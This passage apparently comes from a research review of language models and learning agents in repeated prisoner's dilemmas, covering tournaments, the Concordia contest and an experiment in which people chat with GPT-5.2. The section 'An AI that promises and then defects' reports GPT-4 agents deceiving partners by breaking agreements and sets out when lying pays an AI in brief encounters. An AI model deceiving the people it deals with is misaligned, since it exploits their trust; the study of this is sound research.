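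People would differ from the mixed pool's fixed strategies in important ways. Many of the strategies that Kasberger and colleagues found among people wait for more than one defection before punishing, and a strategy that remembers only the last round cannot count defections. People also change their behaviour during a game and may care about fairness. Early in training, Weis and colleagues' agents tried to extort each other at the start of a game. If a fully trained agent still did so, another agent might give in because that was its best reply, while a person might refuse and defect, even if that lowered their own score.

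Weis and colleagues' agents saw only moves and rewards, and agents in the contest could communicate only through their actions in the game. An agent that could announce its strategy might not need to spend the opening rounds testing its partner, but it would have to judge whether its partner's announcements were true. Training against many partners could teach an agent to do this if some of them lied, but these experiments don't show whether it would.

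It is also unclear how agents from the mixed pool would do with other learning algorithms. S++ switches between strategies within a game and can punish for several rounds, and a Q-learning program may still be exploring after thousands of rounds. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to much larger models, which already adapt in context and learn from varied material. Their own networks were far smaller and played only one game. Researchers have tested larger models separately. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), for example, describes a 2024 contest for language-model agents.

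## Language models in tournaments against unfamiliar opponents

Before each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program sends the language model a text containing the rules, the payoffs and the history of the game. The model replies with its choice, often after a few sentences of reasoning. Its weights stay fixed, so it can adjust to a partner only through in-context adaptation. Weis and colleagues had to train this ability into their small networks.

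A language model's training text almost certainly included accounts of Axelrod's tournaments, descriptions of tit-for-tat and the textbook argument for defecting in the last round. Good results against an unfamiliar opponent could therefore reflect a general skill at dealing with strangers, or well-known advice and trained habits that happen to suit the game.

### Tournaments with three chances of stopping

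*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments that mixed language models with classic strategies. Six began with 24 players: two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and a player that moves at random. Every player played every other, with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Strategies that earned more than average could then gain copies, which replaced copies of the other strategies. This continued for five phases.

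Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round and lasted at most 30 rounds. The prompt stated this probability and told the models to maximise their total score. The table shows how often they cooperated.

| Models | Chance of stopping | Belief threshold | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 10% | 6% | 63% | 81% |
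| Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25% | 20% | 47% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and GPT-4o mini (2024) | 10% | 6% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini | 25% | 20% | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini | 75% | None | 2% | 96% |

In the first four rows the belief thresholds are low, and at least four of the ten classic strategies were conditional cooperators, so it made sense to start by cooperating. In the last row δ is only 0.25, and no belief about the partner justifies cooperation. Even against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns an expected 4 points, compared with 5.3 for steady defection.

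Gemini 2.5 Flash switched almost completely to defection in that tournament and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out by the third phase. The only strategy that survived alongside Gemini was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with defection, so by the end nearly every round was mutual defection, which gave each player 1 point. Gemini had adapted correctly to a short game, but this left the whole population with low scores.

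In the other tournaments, the models scored fairly well but did not come first. Across all the tournaments with the newer pair, their average payoffs ranked between fourth and eighth among the 12 kinds of player. When the game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.79 points a round and GPT-4o mini 2.80, close to the 3 points from steady mutual cooperation. The highest scorer under that condition was a Bayesian program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. Those four included tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so the program was built with information about some of its opponents.

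Gemini was less successful against grim trigger, an unforgiving strategy. It cooperated in only about 70 per cent of rounds and averaged 21.9 points a match, while steady cooperation would have earned about 29 in a match of average length.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance. The contrast between the two newer models may also have little to do with which company made each one. Gemini 2.5 Flash came out about a year after GPT-4o mini and belongs to a generation of models that can reason at length before answering.

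### What the models already knew

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models reasoned about the game instead of recalling what to do. Matches ended at random and some opponents moved at random, so no memorised sequence of moves could have fitted these matches. The models also played differently from each other, although they were presumably trained on much the same literature. In a sample of the models' written explanations, most referred to the opponent's behaviour or the likely length of the match.

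In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of stopping after each round, Gemini wrongly calculated in one explanation that the match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33. It then cooperated, which it almost never did in that tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning shapes the move. But in the same explanation Gemini recommended tit-for-tat by name, citing the strategy's record in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so it was also drawing on its training data.

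Given these arguments, the models are probably not recalling moves by rote, but they may still be applying general lessons from the literature, such as "cooperate if the game will probably continue". People who have taken a course in game theory also apply such lessons, and this works well as long as the new situation resembles the textbook one. A tournament with the standard payoffs and the standard opposing strategies does not test how the models play in situations that differ from the textbook.

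Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used a much larger field of 240 classic strategies. Their prompt told the model that it was playing an iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked it to "cooperate" or "defect", which made the game easy to recognise. Some matches lasted 50 rounds, a number the players knew, and others had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. The researchers repeated each pairing 20 times and concluded that language models did at least as well as the best classic strategies.

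This is weaker evidence than the size of the field suggests. The paper does not name the models, so readers cannot tell which generation the result describes. It also emphasises wins, which are a poor measure of success in this game. A player that always defects never loses a match, yet tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments on total points. It did so even though it can never win a match, because it defects only after its partner has.

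Singh and colleagues also tested how quickly players adapt when an opponent changes strategy mid-match, and compared the models with ten people. According to the paper's introduction, the models adapted more slowly than people, but in its results a model recovered in 3.7 rounds and people took 5.4. Against opponents that did not change strategy, people cooperated in 78.5 per cent of moves and averaged 4.12 points. If that is an average per round, it is impossible, because a cooperative move earns at most 3 points and a defection at most 5, so the average could not exceed about 3.4.

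### Forgiving a defection

In an early experiment, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, which suggested that language models play unforgiving strategies.

In that game, permanent defection also earned GPT-4 the temptation payoff every time, because the partner went on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. The same behaviour would lose points against a partner that had defected by accident and retaliated when punished. The experiment shows that GPT-4 did not resume cooperation when its partner invited it to, but a player that only wanted the most points would have made the same moves.

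Other models forgave defection more readily than Gemini. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's last tournament, four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (2024) played with four Bayesian and four random players. After cooperating with a partner that defected, Claude cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 9 per cent. Despite its leniency, Claude grew from four copies to five, while GPT-4o mini fell to three. Gemini and the Bayesian player finished with six each.

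These rates can change with the opponents a model faces. In the earlier tournament with the same 10 per cent chance of stopping, GPT-4o mini cooperated after such a defection only 16 per cent of the time. The researchers used the same model in both tournaments but changed its opponents, which gave it different histories to respond to.

### Differences between developers and generations

*Nicer Than Humans*, an early study, found that Llama 2 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and GPT-3.5 (2022) all cooperated more than people had in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiments. Later models vary too much for such a generalisation. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Most games lasted ten rounds, a number given in the prompt. Affonso replaced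 "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters that changed from trial to trial, to make the game harder to recognise.

| Developer | Model | Released | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 50.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 2025 | 38.5% |
| | GPT-4.1 nano | 2025 | 15.1% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 6.3% |
| | GPT-5 nano | 2025 | 1.5% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 48.4% |
| **Google** | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 8.3% |
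| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 28.5% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 56.8% |
| **Anthropic** | Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning | 2025 | 39–40% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 71.5% |

Cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition, so the gaps in cooperation are probably not explained by some models' inability to follow the rules.

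Affonso overstates part of the change. He describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models, but that compares a "mini" model with a smaller "nano" one. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini, cooperation fell eightfold. He also writes that a company making that upgrade would see 33 times as much defection, but his figures imply that defection would rise from about 50 to 94 per cent, which is less than double.

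A more serious problem with comparing the small and large models is that they met different opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. A model that cooperates conditionally will cooperate more often when its opponents do. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent defected. If its opponents had cooperated in half of all rounds, it would have cooperated in about 49 per cent of rounds after the first, far below the reported 71.5 per cent.

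The same caution applies to GPT-5.4's apparent recovery from the low cooperation rates of GPT-5 mini and nano. It doesn't apply to GPT-5 nano's own low rate, because that model hardly responded to its partner, cooperating 2.1 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 1.0 per cent after its partner defected. Llama 3.3 70B (2024) cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14 per cent) than after its partner defected (22 per cent).

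Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of how cooperative a model is. This fits Anthropic's four larger models, which all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, but it fits other developers poorly. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent and Google's from 8.3 to 56.8. When he grouped the models by the wording of their reasoning, they separated by developer only when the data included Anthropic's models.

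He also divides the reciprocating models into those that resemble tit-for-tat, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and "grudge-holders" that resemble grim trigger, such as Gemini 3 Flash, which cooperated only 0.3 per cent of the time after a defection. But that low rate fits both strategies, because tit-for-tat never cooperates immediately after a defection either. Telling them apart requires seeing what a player does once its partner cooperates again, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4.

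*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares older models that answer in a single pass, such as GPT-4o (2024), with GPT-5.2 (2025), Gemini 3 (2025) and Claude 4.6 (2026), which can reason before answering. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) enters strategies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, all from 2026, in matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move has a 10 per cent chance of coming out wrong. The newest models in any of these experiments date from early 2026, and cooperation changed so much from one generation to the next that the results may not hold for models released since.

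### Negotiating with strangers in words

The models in these tournaments saw moves but could not talk to their opponents. The 2024 Concordia contest put language-model agents in situations where they had to talk. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 9B (2024). The teams supplied only the code around the model, which organised the agent's memory, calculations and prompts.

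The contest had five settings. In one, contestants on a reality show talked before playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. In the others, merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, workers decided whether to strike, and village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders. The agents described their intended actions in ordinary language, and a program called the game master determined what happened.

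Teams could practise on published scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 new ones with unfamiliar characters. As in Melting Pot, copies of an agent were sometimes the majority and sometimes a minority among strangers. Most of the strangers were open to cooperation, but the organisers included some who were not, to test whether agents could protect themselves.

An agent's score depended on what it achieved for itself. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding arrangements that also benefited others, so the score was a reasonable measure of cooperation. They rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible in that scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426, and agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario but did poorly in most.

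The organisers ranked the agents using Elo ratings, a system from chess that calculates each player's strength from pairwise results. The leader had 1,588 points and a simple baseline called the rational agent had 1,477. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that lead would be expected to do better than the baseline about 65 per cent of the time. In a separate analysis, only five agents scored significantly higher than the baseline.

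The organisers labelled each scenario beforehand with the abilities they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The gap between the best agents and the baseline was widest on persuasion, while the weakest agents were particularly bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging such behaviour corresponds to punishing a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, but in conversation an agent also has to recognise that someone has broken a norm and find a response that works.

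Some failures were more basic. Agents lost track of their goals, got distracted, or acted selfishly when their code called for cooperation. Gemma sometimes produced nothing relevant. A larger model might have avoided many of these mistakes, so the average score is weak evidence of what language models could achieve by 2026.

Overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of the practice material, is a more lasting concern. Several teams reported that their agents did much better in the practice scenarios than in the final ones. The rankings also changed with the partners. When leading agents played each other and the baseline in a final round, the agent that had been fourth came first, and the previous leader came last of six, below the baseline.

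Even in that final round, the partners were not entirely unfamiliar, because they all ran on Gemma 2. Two agents with the same underlying model are likely to phrase and interpret offers similarly, an advantage that neither would have with a different model or a person. The contest also does not show how much conversation helped, because the organisers did not compare the games with silent versions.

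### General skill or trained habit

A high cooperation rate in a long game is weak evidence of skill. Cooperating is usually in a player's interest when δ is high, so a player that cooperates out of habit can look the same as a skilled one that adapts to incentives. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini cooperated at almost the same rate when the game had a 10 per cent chance of stopping, and differed clearly only when that chance rose to 75 per cent.

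When players know how long a game will last, they know that no one can punish a defection in the final round. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent that Affonso cites for people.

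Against tit-for-tat, with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points. Cooperating throughout earns 30, so Claude's tendency not to defect at the end loses it at most 2 points with such a partner. Defecting throughout, as GPT-5 nano nearly always did, earns 14, which is 18 points less than defecting only in the last round.

Claude may also have had no reason to maximise its points. Affonso's prompts gave the rules and the history and asked for a choice, apparently without telling the model to score as highly as possible. A model that cooperates in the last round could be pursuing a different goal, such as fairness, which its explanations often mentioned. Payne and Alloui-Cros did tell their models to maximise their scores, so GPT-4o mini's cooperation in very short games is clearer evidence of a habit that persists despite the incentives.

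Changing partners every round should also reduce cooperation, since a partner whom a player will not meet again cannot reward it later. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested this with five small models: Falcon 7B (2023), Gemma 7B (2024), Llama 3.1 8B (2024), Qwen 2.5 7B (2024) and Phi-mini-MoE (2025). They disguised the two moves as the colours blue and yellow. In an earlier experiment, people had cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. When partners changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50. Qwen cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners.

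This looks like pure habit, but the habit may be choosing the first option rather than cooperating. Blue always stood for cooperation and came first in the prompt, so either habit would have produced the same result. Affonso avoided this problem by varying the letters and their order. Gao and Raffo also reported no statistical tests, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

There is less evidence on how payoffs affect cooperation. Affonso included harsher and milder versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but his headline rates combine them, so they do not show whether models cooperated more when cooperation was worth more.

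Instructions strongly affect how often language models cooperate. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two copies of GPT played a five-round prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt described both as concerned with fairness, they cooperated nearly 100 per cent of the time. When it described both as selfish, they cooperated less than 10 per cent of the time, although the points at stake were the same. A copy described as fair cooperated in less than 20 per cent of rounds when its partner was described as selfish.

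Such descriptions change the model's goal as well as the wording, so a large change in behaviour is appropriate and does not show that the model ignores incentives. Smaller changes in presentation that keep the goal the same would better test whether its behaviour is stable. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) does this with GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 (2025), using 30 runs for each version of the setup.

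Instructions also make it harder to call a model cooperative, because a prompt can make the same model either a reliable partner or a constant defector. The other player normally cannot see the prompt, so knowing which model it faces only partly helps it predict how that model will play.

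## People chatting with a language model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

S# could exchange only preset phrases with people, who did not know it was a program. In Anwar and Georgalos's study, participants could write whatever they liked to GPT-5.2, a language model that OpenAI released in late 2025, and knew they were dealing with a machine. The October 2026 version of the study covers 234 people in four treatments. The March version covered 126 people in two treatments and used human data from someone else's experiment, and its conclusion about whether people cooperate less with an AI was different.

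### The game and the four treatments

Each participant played seven supergames, 30 rounds in all, with a continuation probability of 0.8. A player earned 37 points for defecting on a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

With five expected rounds, two grim-trigger players earn 150 points each and two constant defectors earn 85 each. If the two kinds meet, the grim-trigger player earns 68 and the defector 105. Starting to cooperate therefore pays if

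150p + 68(1 − p) ≥ 105p + 85(1 − p)

which gives a belief threshold of 17/62, or about 0.27. A player who thinks that three partners in ten are conditional cooperators should open with cooperation.

In three treatments, the partner was GPT-5.2, which began each supergame with no memory of earlier ones. One group could not chat with it, another chatted before the first round of each supergame, and a third chatted before every round. In the fourth treatment, people chatted with each other before every round.

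### One conversation was enough

The table shows how often participants cooperated. It leaves out GPT-5.2's own moves.

| Treatment | All rounds | First rounds | Later rounds | Last three supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI, no chat** | 49% | 58% | 46% | 55% |
| **AI, one chat per supergame** | 84% | 92% | 82% | 84% |
| **AI, chat every round** | 85% | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| **Person, chat every round** | 76% | 83% | 74% | 80% |

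A single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. The effect shrank to 29 points in the last three supergames, because people who couldn't chat became more cooperative as they gained experience.

Defecting against GPT-5.2 was usually a mistake. Against a tit-for-tat partner, someone who defects in the first round and then cooperates can expect 133 points, compared with 150 for cooperating throughout. People without chat had to discover this by playing, while those with chat received messages from GPT-5.2 explaining in advance how it would respond.

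The researchers ran the no-chat and human-partner treatments in a different laboratory from the other two treatments. Differences between the groups of participants are unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but they could matter for smaller gaps.

Anwar and Georgalos report that Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) found that communication also increases cooperation with language models in one-shot games. The belief threshold has more trouble explaining this result, because no belief about the partner makes cooperation profitable in a single round. Some people may cooperate anyway because they want to return a partner's cooperation or feel bound by what they have said.

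In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Wang and Hui, 2025), thirty people each played three 50-round games, without conversation, against language-model agents introduced as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. Anwar and Georgalos describe the play as broadly cooperative. About half of the choices in the no-chat treatment were also cooperative, so people can cooperate with a language model without talking to it. However, 50 rounds give them much longer to learn how it plays than a supergame of about five.

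### Whether people cooperate less with the AI

When they could chat every round, people cooperated 8.4 points more with GPT-5.2 than with each other (p = 0.051). The data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to an advantage of about 17 points for the AI. In the last three supergames, the gap was 3.0 points (p = 0.562), with a plausible range of roughly 7 points in favour of human partners to 13 in favour of the AI. The experiment found no evidence that people who could chat cooperated less with the AI than with other people, but it is too small to rule out a modest difference of that kind among experienced players.

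Even these ranges may be too narrow, because they allow for links among one person's choices but not between different people's choices. Two people who play together influence each other, and each carries that experience to the next partner. People who play with a freshly reset AI don't affect other participants this way.

The gap narrowed because cooperation between people rose from about 74 per cent in the first four supergames to 80 per cent in the last three, while cooperation with the AI slipped from about 86 to 83 per cent. Playing with GPT-5.2 seems to have helped people cooperate early on, but not to have given them a lasting advantage.

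In March, Anwar and Georgalos had concluded almost the opposite, that people cooperate readily with an AI but never come to trust it as they trust each other. Cooperation with GPT-5.2 levelled off at about 82 per cent, while human pairs reached 94 per cent with one chat and 99 per cent with repeated chat by the last three supergames. The data on human pairs came from Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, an experiment with the same payoff table, continuation probability and number of supergames.

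The October version notes that the two games differ because, in the data it uses from Dvorak and Fehrler, each move produces a signal that is wrong one time in ten, and the payoffs depend on the signal. So two cooperators average 27 points instead of 30, while a player who defects on a cooperator averages 35. With these payoffs, the belief threshold is 0.40 instead of 0.27.

With chat in every round, Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs cooperated 90 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Anwar and Georgalos's human pairs. Dvorak and Fehrler's higher threshold should have made cooperation harder, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps the participants or how each laboratory ran its sessions. The two human benchmarks differ by more than the AI and human partners do in the new experiment, so the choice of benchmark could reverse the conclusion.

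Anwar and Georgalos also suggest that people cooperate less with an AI than with each other when they can't chat, and that chat removes this difference. Their experiment cannot establish this because it has no treatment in which people play each other without chat. In the only available comparison, from Dvorak and Fehrler's noisier game, people without chat cooperated more with GPT-5.2 (49 per cent of the time) than with each other (26 per cent). People did often defect on an AI that had opened by cooperating, as in Karpus and colleagues' experiments, but they might have done the same to a person who opened that way.

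### Estimating what strategies people used

A cooperation rate of 85 per cent could come from people who cooperate whatever their partner does, with occasional lapses, or from people who cooperate only while their partner does. To tell them apart, Anwar and Georgalos used Dal Bó and Fréchette's method of fitting a mixture of strategies to people's choices, as Kasberger and colleagues did.

If a strategy predicts m of a participant's n moves correctly, and people carry out their strategy with probability γ in each round, then the probability of seeing those moves is

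γ^m (1 − γ)^(n − m)

The method then finds the value of γ and the share of each strategy that together make everyone's moves most likely.

Suppose a participant cooperates for 30 rounds with partners who also cooperate throughout. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all predict every move, so the data fit all three equally well. If a partner instead defects once and the participant still cooperates in the next round, always cooperate predicts all 30 moves but tit-for-tat predicts only 29. With γ at 0.95, that one move makes always cooperate 19 times as likely as tit-for-tat (0.95/0.05).

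When people could chat every round, the most common estimated strategy was unconditional cooperation among those playing the AI and tit-for-tat among those playing another person. People may have felt less need to be on guard with the AI because it had announced its rule and kept to it.

The estimates are fragile, however, because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people had few chances to show how they would react to defection. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that high cooperation limits how well the method can separate conditional from unconditional cooperators. In the March estimates for repeated chat, which group had more unconditional cooperators depended on the supergames counted. They made up 40 per cent of the people who played the AI over all seven supergames, but 12 per cent over the last three. Among Dvorak and Fehrler's participants, who played other people, the share rose from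 31 to 71 per cent.

### Who promised and who threatened

The chats were free-form, so the researchers wrote a codebook to sort them and turned it into a program that searches the text for particular kinds of phrase. They then compared the program's results with their own coding of a sample. On conversations they had not used to develop the program, it agreed with the final human coding of the stated strategy in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent agreement between the two human coders.

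In the table, each percentage is a share of contributions, where a contribution is everything that one speaker wrote in one chat.

| Content | AI, one chat | Person to AI, one chat | AI, every round | Person to AI, every round | Person to person, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to cooperate | 98% | 39% | 99% | 27% | 45% |
| Threat to punish | 96% | 11% | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| Identifiable rule for the game | 98% | 21% | 80% | 3% | 3% |
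| Question about strategy | 5% | 34% | 2% | 30% | 17% |
| Social or emotional remark | 9% | 18% | 7% | 19% | 9% |

Most of the talk about strategy came from GPT-5.2, which nearly always promised to cooperate and usually explained what it would do if the other player defected, most often by describing some form of tit-for-tat. People asked it questions and made promises, but seldom stated a rule for how they would play. When people chatted with each other, none of their 932 contributions contained a threat of punishment. People made more social remarks to the AI than to other people, although the March version of the paper, which used different coding and different human data, had reported colder conversations with the AI.

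Anwar and Georgalos conclude that promises are almost always kept, while threats are carried out only about half the time. When a player had promised to cooperate if their partner did, and the partner had cooperated or the game was just starting, the player cooperated in 94 per cent of cases with one chat and 98 per cent with repeated chat. With repeated chat, players made 108 threats just after their partner had defected, and they then defected in 54 of those cases.

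These figures combine both sides of the conversation, but GPT-5.2 wrote about 95 per cent or more of the conditional promises in both treatments and about 544 of the 558 threats in the repeated-chat treatment. Even if all 14 human threats were among the 108 cases, GPT-5.2 must have carried out between 43 and 57 per cent of its own threats. The finding about unfulfilled threats is therefore mainly about the language model.

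Some of the 54 unfulfilled threats may have been forgiveness rather than bluffs. In this treatment, players chat after seeing the previous round's moves and before making their next ones. If a person defects, apologises and promises to stop, GPT-5.2 might agree to cooperate and warn that it will punish any further defection. The coding would count this as an unfulfilled threat because there was a threat, a recent defection and no punishment, even though GPT-5.2 did what it said.

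If GPT-5.2 did let half of all defections go unpunished, people would have only a weak incentive to cooperate. A player who always defects would earn 37 points in the first round, then either 37 or 17 with equal probability, an average of 27, in each of the four expected rounds after that. The total is 145 points, just short of the 150 from steady cooperation. If GPT-5.2 punished fewer than 44 per cent of defections, constant defection would earn more than cooperation. People who believed its threats would have had a stronger incentive to cooperate than those who tested them.

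The evidence that people keep their promises to a machine is weaker than the combined figures suggest. The clearest data on human promises come from pairs in which both players were people. They cooperated after 85 per cent of contributions that contained a promise and 78 per cent of those that did not, a difference that is not statistically significant. Anwar and Georgalos think that people feel bound by promises they make to a machine. They may be right, but testing this would require reporting people's promises separately.

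### Why further conversations added so little

Anwar and Georgalos find that among Dvorak and Fehrler's participants, one chat before play raised cooperation from 26 to 79 per cent, and chatting every round raised it by another 11 percentage points. With GPT-5.2, chatting every round rather than once raised cooperation by 0.6 points.

They suggest that people use later conversations to renegotiate after a defection. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in almost every supergame and rarely defected first, so there was less to renegotiate. This could explain why the timing of the chat didn't matter. It cannot explain why having a chat mattered, because GPT-5.2 played much the same way without chat, and people cooperated with it only half the time.

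With one chat per supergame, people defected in 18 per cent of rounds after the first, so later conversations could in principle have raised cooperation a good deal. If GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, people must have started most of these breakdowns in cooperation. A conversation can clear up a misunderstanding or reassure someone who has been exploited, but it may have less effect on someone who defected on purpose.

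Another possible explanation is the content of the messages. In 98 per cent of its opening chats, GPT-5.2 stated a rule for the whole supergame, usually including what would happen after a defection. People rarely give each other such complete instructions, so they may have to discuss their agreement again once something goes wrong. Both explanations fit the data because GPT-5.2 both stated its rule clearly and followed it. To tell them apart, an experimenter could limit the AI's first message to a vague "Let's cooperate" while keeping its moves the same.

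The contrast with people may be smaller than it looks. In Dvorak and Fehrler's data, signals were sometimes wrong, so players had errors to explain that did not occur in the game with GPT-5.2. Dvorak and Fehrler report that one conversation before play is enough for high and stable cooperation when players can observe each other's moves accurately. In an earlier version of their paper, they note that, in theory, repeated communication matters most when signals are noisy.

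Wider evidence on people also shows little effect of timing, so GPT-5.2's partners behaved normally in this respect. Anwar and Georgalos cite Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis, *Communication and cooperation in social dilemmas*, which found that communication strongly increases cooperation, with no statistically significant difference between talking once beforehand and talking throughout.

The size of the gain from one chat is not unusual either. Andres (2023) found increases in cooperation of 48 and 57 points between people who could observe each other's moves, depending on the payoff for cooperating with a defector. But Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) found no increase from structured promises among strangers who could monitor only the group, even though the promises were binding.

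### An AI that promises and then defects

GPT-5.2's messages were useful to people largely because its moves matched the messages. Another model, or the same model with different instructions, could send the same messages and defect.

In this game, lying to a partner who retaliates is a poor long-run strategy. Against a grim-trigger player, an AI that promises to cooperate and then always defects earns 105 points, while an honest one earns 150. In a single round, the liar earns 37 points and the honest AI earns 30. An AI that meets each person only briefly therefore has more to gain from deception than one that interacts with them repeatedly.

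Because the belief threshold is low, people could also be right to trust AI promises in general even if they were often cheated. Suppose every AI promises to cooperate, but some always defect. A person should still open with cooperation as long as at least 27 per cent of the AIs are honest, because each lie loses the person 17 points and each successful relationship gains them 45. If people overreacted to a few bad experiences and stopped cooperating, honest AIs would lose too.

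The experiment by Wang and colleagues with selfish, cooperative and fair GPT-4 agents provides some evidence on broken promises. The preprint, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about the selfish agents. They reached agreements to cooperate about as often as pairs of people did, but frequently broke them. Nobody had told the agents to lie, but they had been told to pursue their own interest and to write persuasive messages, and the combination led them to deceive.

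Partners that lied got students to agree, but received less cooperation than any other kind of partner. All the partners in a session were of the same kind, so students could learn that the liars' promises meant little.

People cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve relating how often students cooperated to how often agents broke promises. If the model is an ordinary logistic one, the published coefficients put the peak at about 18 per cent of promises broken. The rise to that peak is small. A student who would cooperate half the time with a completely honest agent would do so about 56 per cent of the time at the peak, and about 29 per cent if the agent broke nine promises in ten.

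This is not good evidence that a machine should lie occasionally, because the three kinds of agent also differed in other ways. Most of the agents that broke a few promises were fair ones, and they did so mainly to avoid risk or an unequal outcome. Students may have responded to this self-protection rather than to the broken promises. An experiment to separate the two would need to vary promise-breaking while keeping the rest of the agent's behaviour fixed.

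People may also discount machine promises before any machine has cheated them. *Trust in times of AI* (Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues, 2023), cited by Anwar and Georgalos, found that AI-written promises were more common than human-written ones but individually less believed, and overall trust stayed about the same. If everyone can effortlessly produce a well-written promise, its wording gives a listener less information, so the listener has to rely more on the moves that follow.

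### A partner that did not need to learn much

GPT-5.2's success is better evidence about talk than about learning, because the model could not learn from one supergame to the next what people in the laboratory tended to do. The people could learn what the model tended to do, since they played it seven times. By the last supergame it was hardly an unfamiliar partner to them, even though they were still strangers to it.

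GPT-5.2 could adapt to the moves and the conversation within a supergame, but it seldom had to. It opened with cooperation, described a rule close to tit-for-tat and waited for the other player to accept. A simple program with a good set of messages might have done nearly as well in this game. The experiment didn't test such a program, so it cannot show how much GPT-5.2's ability to hold a conversation helped beyond clearly stating its strategy.

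GPT-5.2 played one famous game and only had to persuade people to cooperate, whereas S++ had to search for a bargain in each of the tournament's 144 games. A harder test would use a game in which tit-for-tat is a poor choice, such as Chicken against a stubborn partner, or one in which the players first have to work out what cooperation means.
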